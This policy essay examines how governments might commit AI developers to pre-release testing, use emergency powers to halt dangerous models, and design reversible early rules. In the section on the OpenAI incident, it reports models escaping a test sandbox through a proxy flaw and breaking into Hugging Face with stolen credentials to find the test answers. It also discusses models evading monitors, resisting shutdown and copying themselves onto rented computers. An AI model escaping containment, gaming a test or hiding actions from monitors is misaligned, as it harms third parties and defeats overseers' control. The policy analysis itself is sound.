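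WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Under this framework, the WHO's network of laboratories shares flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and a vaccine manufacturer that wants them has to sign a contract. It chooses at least two commitments from a list, which includes:

- donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO
- reserving at least 10% for the WHO to buy at an affordable price
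- licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries

The WHO can negotiate the percentages within a range of 5% to 20%. They apply to production "in real time", so the WHO gets its share as the vaccine is made, without waiting for richer customers to get theirs first. The WHO has estimated that the contracts would give it more than 400 million doses in total. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay a total of about $28 million a year, half of the network's running costs in 2010.

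Companies sign mainly because they need the viruses. Asking them before a pandemic also helps, because the promise requires little of them at that point. No desperate government is bidding for the doses yet, and their competitors face similar terms.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose a company is deciding whether to promise a 60-day delay for any model that fails a safety test. A delay would cost it $500 million, and it thinks its next model has a 5% chance of failing, so the expected cost of signing now is $25 million. If it waits until the model has failed, signing would cost the full $500 million, and it would refuse.

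Governments lack an equivalent of the virus samples that give the WHO bargaining power with flu vaccine manufacturers. They could offer AI developers classified information about how attackers use AI, or make a testing agreement a condition of selling models to government departments. Any such bargaining power can decline. Manufacturers can increasingly design a flu vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence without a physical sample, which weakens the WHO's position. Similarly, a developer with enough private customers may not need government contracts.

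Nobody has yet tested the framework in a flu pandemic, and it did not apply to Covid-19, which is not influenza. A government could also stop its manufacturers from exporting the promised doses. The contracts are still better than the American AI agreements at showing what a company owes, because anyone can work it out from them. An AI equivalent would specify a number of days, an amount of computing power and a list of models.

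### How access agreements fail

Companies may give less access as the disadvantages of openness grow for them. CNAS predicted this in 2025, and METR's experience offers some evidence for it. In an exercise early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from cases it notes, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions.

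By November, METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just the preset categories it had described in October. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The comparison is imperfect, because research methods are more valuable to competitors than most safety findings. But evidence about AI that speeds up AI research is also what a government most needs to know how much warning time it has left.

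Britain's Parliament has run into this problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. On the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's concern about competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it secret. An agreement signed beforehand could have named a public body entitled to see everything. It could also require a company to give, say, six months' public notice before withdrawing, so legislators have time to respond.

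Testing time can shrink even when access continues. TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* that METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than an earlier model. METR thought more work might have revealed greater abilities, and said that testing before release was not enough by itself. A company racing a competitor saves time by shortening tests, and a voluntary agreement that sets no minimum testing time allows this.

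The American 30-day period would often be too short even if companies used all of it. Suppose testing takes three weeks, a decision one month and the prepared measure two months, as in the earlier hypothetical example of a prepared government. Testers would finish nine days before release, but the measure would take effect almost 12 weeks after it. For the measure to take effect before release, testers would need the model about 16 weeks in advance, or the developer would have to hold the model back while officials decide.

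If a developer can release its model once the testing period ends, testers who lack the staff or computing power to finish in time have in effect approved it. The developer would also gain from supplying documents slowly. American merger law handles this better. Companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days, but the authorities can extend the wait by demanding more information, and they can ask a court to block the deal. An access agreement could start the testing period only when testers have everything they need, and allow them one extension if they publish a reason. Developers would reasonably want a limit, since an understaffed agency could otherwise hold up a harmless product indefinitely.

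The most serious failure is that a bad result may have no consequences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, more than three months after the date it covers, and no government had promised to act if an outside evaluator reached such a conclusion.

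Developers and governments can agree on the test and its consequence in the same document. For example, a model that passes a stated level on a cyber range might have to stay off the market until testers confirm that its safeguards work or 60 days pass. The developer would still be strongly tempted to break its word. In the invented example, a delay costs the company $500 million, so a contractual penalty of $100 million would not deter it. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million, or an official would need the legal power to stop the release.

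## Giving officials emergency powers in advance

Officials can stop a release against the developer's wishes only if they already have standing emergency powers. Most governments have a few such powers, but legislators usually wrote them for wars, hostile foreign states or natural disasters. In June 2026, the US government used an export law against two AI models.

### Old powers and new targets

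Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find software flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later in June.

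Export controls can therefore stop public use of a model within days, but here they did so partly by accident. A developer that could check passports would have kept serving Americans, including criminals. The controls also do little about a model that only American employees use inside the company. Companies have few ways to object, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. LawAI wrote that summer that the government had been "caught by surprise", had improvised with powers that were not designed for frontier AI, and had given the affected company no due process.

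The best-known American emergency law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad and, on the same day, block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The president could use it to stop a foreign company from selling access to a dangerous model in the United States. In 2024 the Commerce Department relied on it to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

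IEEPA is much less suited to an American company's model, and courts have resisted reading the act broadly. It exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied partly on that exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. A developer would argue that a chatbot's answers are informational too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, refusing to find so large a power in a few general words. A president who used the act to shut down a domestic model would be asking the courts for a similarly broad reading.

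The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly helps the government get things made. Under it, the president can require companies to put defence contracts first and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president could sign such an order in a day, and might try to stop an AI model by allocating its data centres to other work, but that would strain the law. Courts have given the government wide latitude when it wanted military goods sooner. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted even informal pressure on an aircraft maker to deliver military orders first. But in 1952, with the act already in force, the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize the country's steel mills without a statute that clearly allowed it.

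Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, ministers can make regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament could do, including banning an activity or taking over property. They must believe the need is urgent and that existing law may be too slow or too weak. If a text were ready to sign, they could make the regulations within hours. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

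Geography is the main limit on the British power. Ministers could switch off a model running in a British data centre, but if it ran in Virginia they could only order British internet companies to block it. Ministers did not use the act even for Covid-19, so courts have not had to rule on how far it reaches. A judge could still strike down regulations that breached the Human Rights Act.

The European Commission's powers under the AI Act, usable since August 2026, are the only ones here that legislators wrote for AI models. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that refuses. Normally it would first ask for documents, test the model and discuss remedies with the company, which could take weeks or months. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. EU courts have not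 yet ruled on any of this.

Officials would therefore find it very hard to use any of these laws to stop an unreleased model that an American company uses only in-house. Such a model was involved in the most serious incident so far, in July 2026.

### The OpenAI incident

OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its models' usual safeguards for an internal test of their hacking abilities. The test involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that was still unreleased, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). They were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a closed-off set of machines. But they found a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, a program that fetches software for machines without direct internet access, and used it to reach the open internet.

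From there they used stolen credentials and additional unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's live systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026). They were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it found no sign of changes to the public models it hosts.

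Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident as one reason for the bill. But Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July, so the drafters probably finished it before anyone outside the two companies knew about the break-in.

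### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have applied

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users, suspend a model or shut it down. After a "covered incident", the secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability in proportion to the danger. The secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

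An incident counts if a model does one of the following:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage through behaviour its developer did not intend
- hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- pursues a goal its developer did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

All four apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the OpenAI breach began during such a test, which suggests the bill would not have covered the event its sponsors cite.

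The text does not settle whether the exemption still applied once the models reached the internet. It defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the models had left it. OpenAI could answer that the models were still working on the test, which made their behaviour "other structured testing", a phrase that the bill does not define. A court might accept either argument, and an official deciding during an incident could not know which.

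The other obstacle is harder to overcome. The bill covers a company only for technology it offers to third parties, so it would not apply to an unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol might have qualified, but an order against it alone would have left the unreleased model running.

The revenue threshold could also exempt new models. The law applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, a model released in March has no revenue from the previous year, so the law wouldn't cover it until at least the following January, when it may no longer be the most dangerous one on the market. The drafters presumably meant all of a company's large models, and a court might read the phrase that way.

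The secretary could fix some of this by regulation, since the bill requires yearly updates to the definitions of the companies and technology it covers. But the bill doesn't let the secretary change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could narrow the testing exemption. Congress could do so in one sentence, by saying that the exemption applies only while the model's actions stay inside the test environment. Companies could still test dangerous behaviour in a sandbox without having to report each time the model succeeds at it.

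The bill also has a timing problem. The secretary has to determine that an incident "has occurred" before issuing an order, so a frightening test result or a warning from an employee is not enough. Companies then have 15 days to report an incident. If the government learns of an escape only from the company's report, even an immediate order could come two weeks after the escape.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

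The other main bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary act before any harm occurs. The secretary could issue an order in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning a present or impending danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in one of a few ways, such as carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. An order could stop a model's development or internal use as well as its release.

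The damage at Hugging Face in the July incident was nowhere near $1 billion, so the secretary could not have relied on it. The two models had just broken out of one company and into another, which gave some grounds for concern, but the secretary would still have had to show that they might go on to cause a disaster of that size.

The procedure has two stages. The secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. It takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lapses after 45 days at most. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. The secretary must make a written finding to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding.

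The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional order ends on day 45. Without a renewal, the longest possible suspension is 135 days (45 + 90).

Until the secretary issues a final order, courts can review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If the secretary instead lets the provisional order lapse, a company could lose 45 days of business without a judge ever asking whether the government had a good reason. The bill does stop the secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

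According to Lori Trahan's office, the independent bodies that would check the very largest developers would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. The emergency power covers every developer above the bill's computing threshold, but the smaller ones would have no such body to check them.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over $100 million of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million from the technology | Over 10²⁶ computing operations, with no minimum revenue |
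| Trigger | A listed incident "has occurred" outside testing | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Models in internal use only | Apparently not covered | Covered |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Duration | No expiry date | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable without limit |
| Review | Appeal to the secretary within 48 hours and to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Hearing within 30 days of a request, then a federal court once an order is final |
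| In force during appeal | Yes, while the secretary reconsiders; a court suspension is not mentioned | Yes, unless the court suspends a final order |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |
| Status | House Homeland Security Committee | House Energy and Commerce Committee |

The FRONTIER Act would let an official stop a model before anyone is hurt, but the official would have to predict a very large disaster. The AI Kill Switch Act requires no prediction, but officials could act only after something had gone wrong. A better bill would combine the two triggers, allowing a short restriction after an escape or an attempt to resist shutdown and requiring evidence of catastrophic risk for a longer one.

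The fines are large but would not always be enough. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model might prefer to pay the fine than shut the model down. The prison terms and court orders available under the FRONTIER Act are therefore more useful than its fines. The AI Kill Switch Act also lets the government go to court, but has no criminal penalty.

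Neither bill clearly deals with a model that has copied itself onto rented computers. Both direct their orders mainly at the developer. The FRONTIER Act also binds anyone who knowingly works with the developer on the suspended activity, but that doesn't include a cloud company that has an escaped model on its machines. An official would want to order the cloud company to act, but could probably only request its cooperation.

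### Newer proposals and their prospects

On 19 November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a third federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, while still collecting advice on its text. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This trigger sounds broader than the FRONTIER Act's because it mentions no number of deaths, but its breadth will depend largely on how the drafters define "serious".

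California had released recommendations the day before that include mandatory state standards and an emergency shutdown power. These could matter a great deal because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for risk managers, argues that the Californian and federal proposals leave their triggers undefined and assume that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. That criticism is fair for a set of recommendations and an outline, but less fair to the FRONTIER Act, which includes a definition, although nobody has yet specified what test result would count as "impending".

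California's shutdown power might survive the FRONTIER Act. The bill's July text would block new state duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and a shutdown order is none of these. The state's proposed standards are more likely to be blocked. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan published a revised summary on 19 November under which state laws would stand where they protect people better than the federal one. The new bill text had not appeared a week later.

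Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. After safety advocates made similar criticisms, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A law can weaken emergency powers if it replaces improvised powers, such as the June export controls, with a formal power that officials can hardly ever use.

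None of these proposals is law. Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current term ends in early January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which should give the bill a better chance in the next Congress if it fails in this one.

### China's emergency plan

China has added AI to its general system for emergencies. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national emergency plan that lists AI safety among the risks officials should prepare for. The system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. Including AI gives ministries and local governments a reason to decide who is responsible before an incident, which takes fewer resources than most other preparations.

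The plan is much less specific about how officials would know that an AI emergency was coming. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a November 2025 paper, proposes filling this gap with safety policies that leading AI developers, mostly Western, already use. Developers' pre-release tests would correspond to the warning phase, and their safeguards for each level of danger would correspond to prevention. The paper argues that this fits China's existing approach well.

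This is a proposal by researchers, so it is not evidence of what Chinese officials will do. Western safety policies are also only a partial fit for an emergency plan, because they describe what a company will do, while the plan has to set out what the government should do if the company's measures fail.

Under rules from 2023, Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service that breaks the law, even when there is no emergency. But the rules do not cover systems that a company has not offered to the public, which is much the same gap as in the AI Kill Switch Act. Chinese courts rarely stop the government in matters of security, so Chinese officials probably risk less than American ones when they act without a clear legal basis. This lets them respond faster in an emergency, but it also makes abuse harder to correct.

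### A threat that nobody could appeal

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon discouraged Winter and Bullock from supporting wider emergency powers. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company.

The report is accurate. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote publicly on 26 February that the Department of War had threatened to use the act to force the company to remove those limits, and Pentagon officials had told reporters the same. Officials had also threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company's model was a danger and the other that it was essential to national security. The department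 applied the label but is not known to have issued an order under the Defense Production Act. Courts then disagreed about whether to suspend the label while Anthropic's lawsuits continued.

Anthropic could challenge the label in court, but not the threat under the Defense Production Act, because the government had issued no order. An official with the power to shut down a model could make the same kind of threat by privately telling a company that its model will be found dangerous unless the company does what the government wants on some other matter. None of the review procedures in the two House bills would apply to such a threat, since they all start with an order.

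Legislators could require officials to record every time they bring up the emergency power with a company, and to send the record to a congressional committee within a few days. This would add no delay, because the report comes afterwards. It would not stop a determined administration, but a company that complained would have some written evidence.

### What the other safeguards cost in time

Vague triggers invite a different kind of abuse. The trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act is met whenever a model conceals an action from a monitoring system, with no minimum level of harm. Current models sometimes do this in minor ways, so an official who wanted to punish a company could probably find an example.

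The usual safeguard is to make officials apply a published test and write down their reasons. Requiring this before they issue an order might delay it by days or weeks. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of the delay by letting officials issue a provisional order first and the written finding later. The company may then be shut down for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. Congress could shorten that period by letting a court review a provisional order after, say, three days while the order stays in force. This would not delay the order, although the government's lawyers would have to work quickly.

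Declared emergencies also tend to last. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force more than 45 years later because each president renewed it. Congress originally gave itself the power to end such emergencies without the president's agreement, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that kind of power unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 President Trump vetoed a resolution to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full.

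An expiry date doesn't hinder the government at the start of an emergency, and the AI Kill Switch Act should have one. But it does little if the official who issued the order can also renew it indefinitely, as the FRONTIER Act allows. Britain has a stricter rule that requires Parliament to approve emergency regulations within a week. That rule would be risky in the United States because Congress might let a necessary order lapse through inaction. A judge could confirm renewals instead, perhaps after the first 90 days, which would give the government enough time to prepare its case.

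Using a power for an unrelated purpose is the hardest abuse to prevent. The FRONTIER Act deals with it partly by requiring all federal officials, including the president, to use its procedure when they restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if an official restricted its model for that reason in any other way. But an administration could give another reason, such as foreign policy, and use export controls as before. Another drawback is that if the commerce secretary hesitates, nobody else in the federal government can act on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, however obvious the danger.

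Requiring a second signature, for example from the head of the government's testing centre, would be a stronger check. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to consult an under secretary for AI security but not to get their agreement. The delay would depend on whether someone is on call to sign. As a hypothetical example, suppose an escaped model doubles the number of machines it runs on every six hours. A two-hour wait for a signature would let it spread to about 26% more machines, and a 24-hour wait to 16 times as many.

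There might also be nobody to sign, because the American testing centre has often lost its director. The law would need a default. If the second official has not answered within two hours, the order could take effect for three days and then lapse unless that official or a judge approves it. The second official should also be hard to dismiss, because a president who could replace that person at will would effectively control both signatures.

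Even an order given in good faith can do a lot of damage if it is too broad. By the time a model proves dangerous, hospitals or power companies, many of them abroad, may depend on it. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that foreign governments were already uneasy about Washington's control over the models they use, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". Those governments have reason to worry, since customers around the world lost two models overnight in June because of a decision in which they had no say.

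Both House bills allow narrower measures. The summary from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a graduated response, from slowing a model down to shutting it off, and the FRONTIER Act allows an order that covers only particular users or purposes. Working out which customers can safely keep their access takes time, which an official may not have during an escape. Preparing the list beforehand would be quicker, as would restricting everything for a few hours and then restoring essential users first. Officials would have to know who those users are, and no law currently requires anyone to tell them.

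## Making early measures easy to reverse

A government may come to regret a rule based on early evidence, as it may regret an emergency order. Undoing the rule can be difficult even when repealing it is easy.

### Law, cost and practice

A measure is reversible in law if it is fairly easy to end. It is reversible in cost if ending it wastes little of what was spent on it. It is reversible in practice if people then return to their earlier behavior.

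Suppose Congress had passed the audit rules in the Great American AI Act. The rules would expire automatically after three years unless Congress renewed them. But by then, licensed auditors would have hired staff and signed contracts, developers would have planned their releases around two audits a year, and insurers might insist on an audit report even if the law no longer required one. The auditors would lobby for renewal. Some large developers might join them, because rules they already met would be a bigger burden for newer rivals. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is harder to change than people expect, partly because early choices shape later ones.

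Some of what remains after an early measure lapses may be worth having. If a government let its audit rules lapse and the danger arrived later than expected, the government would benefit from having auditors still in business.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is still law, although personal computers soon made it obsolete. It required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to build in a system that blocked copies of copies, and to pay royalties on recorders and blank media. Congress had stand-alone machines in mind, so the act did not cover computers, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not cover an early portable MP3 player either. Congress had set no expiry date and had given no agency the power to change the act's definition of a recorder.

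### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. *There Goes the Sun* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2026) distinguishes these clauses, which belong to a single law, from general sunset laws, which put many agencies or programmes on a timetable for expiry. Many American states have general sunset laws. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) reports that the interval is typically four to twelve years. Before an agency's expiry date, legislative staff or state auditors review it and recommend that legislators let it expire, change it or leave it alone.

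A sunset clause shifts the burden of winning a majority from a law's opponents, who would otherwise have to repeal it, to its supporters, who have to renew it. In a legislature as slow as Congress, this makes a bad law much easier to remove, but a useful one can also lapse because members were busy or one faction held out for concessions.

A review clause without an expiry date keeps useful laws from lapsing, but it also lets bad laws stay in force if legislators ignore the review. Reviews can also lead to stricter rules. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to keep the Act's list of banned practices under review, and in July 2026 legislators added AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The spread of "nudification" apps probably did more to prompt this addition than the review clause did.

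### Whether temporary laws end

*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found that most temporary laws passed by Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had expired, although many scholars have assumed that such laws rarely do. Some of these laws presumably dealt with passing problems, so the finding does not show that legislators readily give up powers they still want. The study also found little sign that legislators were using temporary laws to try out a rule and learn from it.

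Temporary laws grew from 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. In Shomrim's *The political turmoil*, former member Mickey Rosenthal complains that temporary laws have displaced long-term policy because they are easier to pass.

The USA PATRIOT Act is a less encouraging example. Sixteen of its sections were due to expire at the end of 2005, but the renewal that President Bush signed in March 2006 made 14 of them permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*.

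Congress kept an expiry date for the other two and for a related power from 2004. One section allowed wiretaps that followed a suspect from phone to phone. The other, Section 215, let a court order anyone to hand over "any tangible thing" relevant to certain investigations. The 2004 power covered foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group. Congress moved the deadline nine times, by anything from about five weeks to more than four years, according to the dates in Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, and in the earlier Congressional Research Service report. In 2010, after months of debate, it renewed all three powers unchanged for a year, as EPIC's *PATRIOT Act Extension?* records.

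The pattern changed after 2013, when the press reported that the government had been using Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. The powers lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress revived them a day later with new limits. They expired again on 15 March 2020, and a year later Congress had still not renewed them. The government could still use them, however, in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

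The Patriot Act's expiry dates gave critics regular opportunities to demand changes, but the critics won little until the public learned how the government was using Section 215. A sunset clause in an AI law should therefore come with a duty to publish, well before the renewal vote, how often officials used each power and what they found. Otherwise legislators will have little evidence beyond the agency's assurance that it needs the power.

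Some temporary laws are close to permanent in practice because legislatures renew them. *Lasting Legislation* reports that fewer than two dozen American tax provisions had expiry dates in the early 1990s and more than 100 did about a decade later. Budget rules encouraged the increase by making a temporary tax cut look cheaper than a permanent one. Congress renewed several of the important temporary provisions at the end of 2010.

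Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study that compared types of sunset law in American states from 1963 to 2022. The lesson, according to Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, is that these laws work best when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is a real decision. Otherwise, expiry dates become symbolic. Laws that put whole agencies up for renewal had the most consistent benefits, though the size of those benefits varied widely between states. The study looked at whether government became leaner and more efficient, not whether states dropped the right rules.

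Sunset clauses also help bills to pass. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier evidence of this from one American Congress and argues that the clauses make compromise between parties more likely. This could help sponsors of an AI bill. However, *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) argues that legislators should not make a law temporary merely to overcome opposition. The PATRIOT Act supports this argument, since members of Congress who accepted powers because these were temporary saw most of those powers become permanent within five years.

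The legal scholar Jacob Gersen studied the laws that followed the attacks of September 2001. He accepts that temporary laws can have a political "dark side" but thinks they should be the normal choice in some well-defined areas. Early AI rules are a good candidate, because legislators will probably know much more about AI in three years than they do now.

### Thresholds that an agency can change

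An adjustable threshold lets an agency correct a law without new legislation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* lets the Commission change this number by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also designate a particular model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

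The Commission has been slow to use the first power. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The official text of 27 July 2026 still had the old threshold.

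A legislature could prevent this kind of drift by requiring the agency to confirm or change the number every six months and publish its reasons. But the French and German campaign suggests that an agency that can easily update a threshold will also be lobbied to weaken it.

Companies have some reason to prefer a fixed threshold. Winter and Bullock note that early drafts of California's SB 1047 had a definition of a covered model that was easier to update, and they think legislators added the fixed $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups. They also point out that the Commission cannot adjust everything in the AI Act. The Act's duties apply to models rather than companies, and it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

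### Postponing duties

In 2026 the EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties shortly before they were due to start, because the technical standards and the national authorities that would apply them were late (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

| Duty | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
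| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The postponement shows that legislators can correct a premature date, but doing so required a new law. The EU's data protection bodies gave their opinion on the proposal in January, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. Companies that had prepared on time could not recover what they had spent, while those that had gambled on a delay saved money. If this happens often, companies will stop preparing.

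A high-risk system already on sale when the rules begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its maker does not significantly change the design. The 16-month delay for high-risk uses therefore also allows more exempt systems onto the market, and bringing the date forward again would not remove those already on sale.

Legislators could instead have a duty take effect a fixed time, say 12 months, after the standards are ready. Companies would then never have to prepare for standards that do not exist. But anyone able to delay the standards could also delay the duty, so the law would need to set a latest start date.

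### Pilots and temporary holds

A pilot applies a measure to a few companies or for a limited time. The EU's regulatory sandboxes, for example, let companies develop and test AI products under a regulator's supervision. The July regulation allows the European AI Office to run a sandbox for the whole EU and permits more testing in real-world conditions. Regulators can use such schemes to learn which requirements are unclear or needlessly expensive.

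Voluntary pilots reveal less about companies that do not volunteer. Pilots are also poor at measuring protection against rare disasters. If a safeguard is meant to prevent an event with a 1% annual chance, the event probably won't happen during a one-year pilot even if the safeguard is useless. The costs will be visible from the first week, so the results will tend to understate the safeguard's value. A pilot of compulsory testing is better suited to practical questions, such as whether testers can finish in 30 days.

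A temporary hold stops a developer from releasing a model for a fixed period. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers to evaluate models and restrict market access, which could provide a legal basis for a hold in Europe. A hold is easy to reverse in law because it expires automatically. In practice, officials may keep renewing it, since they would be blamed for a disaster after release but not for delaying a useful product. They should have to state at the start what testers will try to find out, and present new evidence for any renewal.

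A hold on release does not help against a model that escapes while its developer is using it internally.

### Acts that nobody can undo

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible act in AI. The developer can take down its own copy, but it cannot delete the copies others have downloaded, make their owners install an update, or stop them from removing the safeguards. Theft has much the same result. Winter and Bullock point out that a developer with secure weights can postpone a release until protective measures are ready, but loses that option once a foreign government or criminal group has the weights.

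Publishing instructions for making a dangerous pathogen is just as final. Publishing a software flaw is less final because engineers can repair the software, though some attackers will have used the flaw by then. A developer can much more easily withdraw a model that customers reach only through its servers, as Anthropic did when it suspended two models in June 2026.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model and testers need 60 days to find out whether it is dangerous.

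| Choice today | If the model proves safe | If it proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights for 60 days | The developer publishes two months late | The developer keeps the weights private |
| Publish at once | There is nothing to correct | Copies stay in use for as long as anyone wants them |

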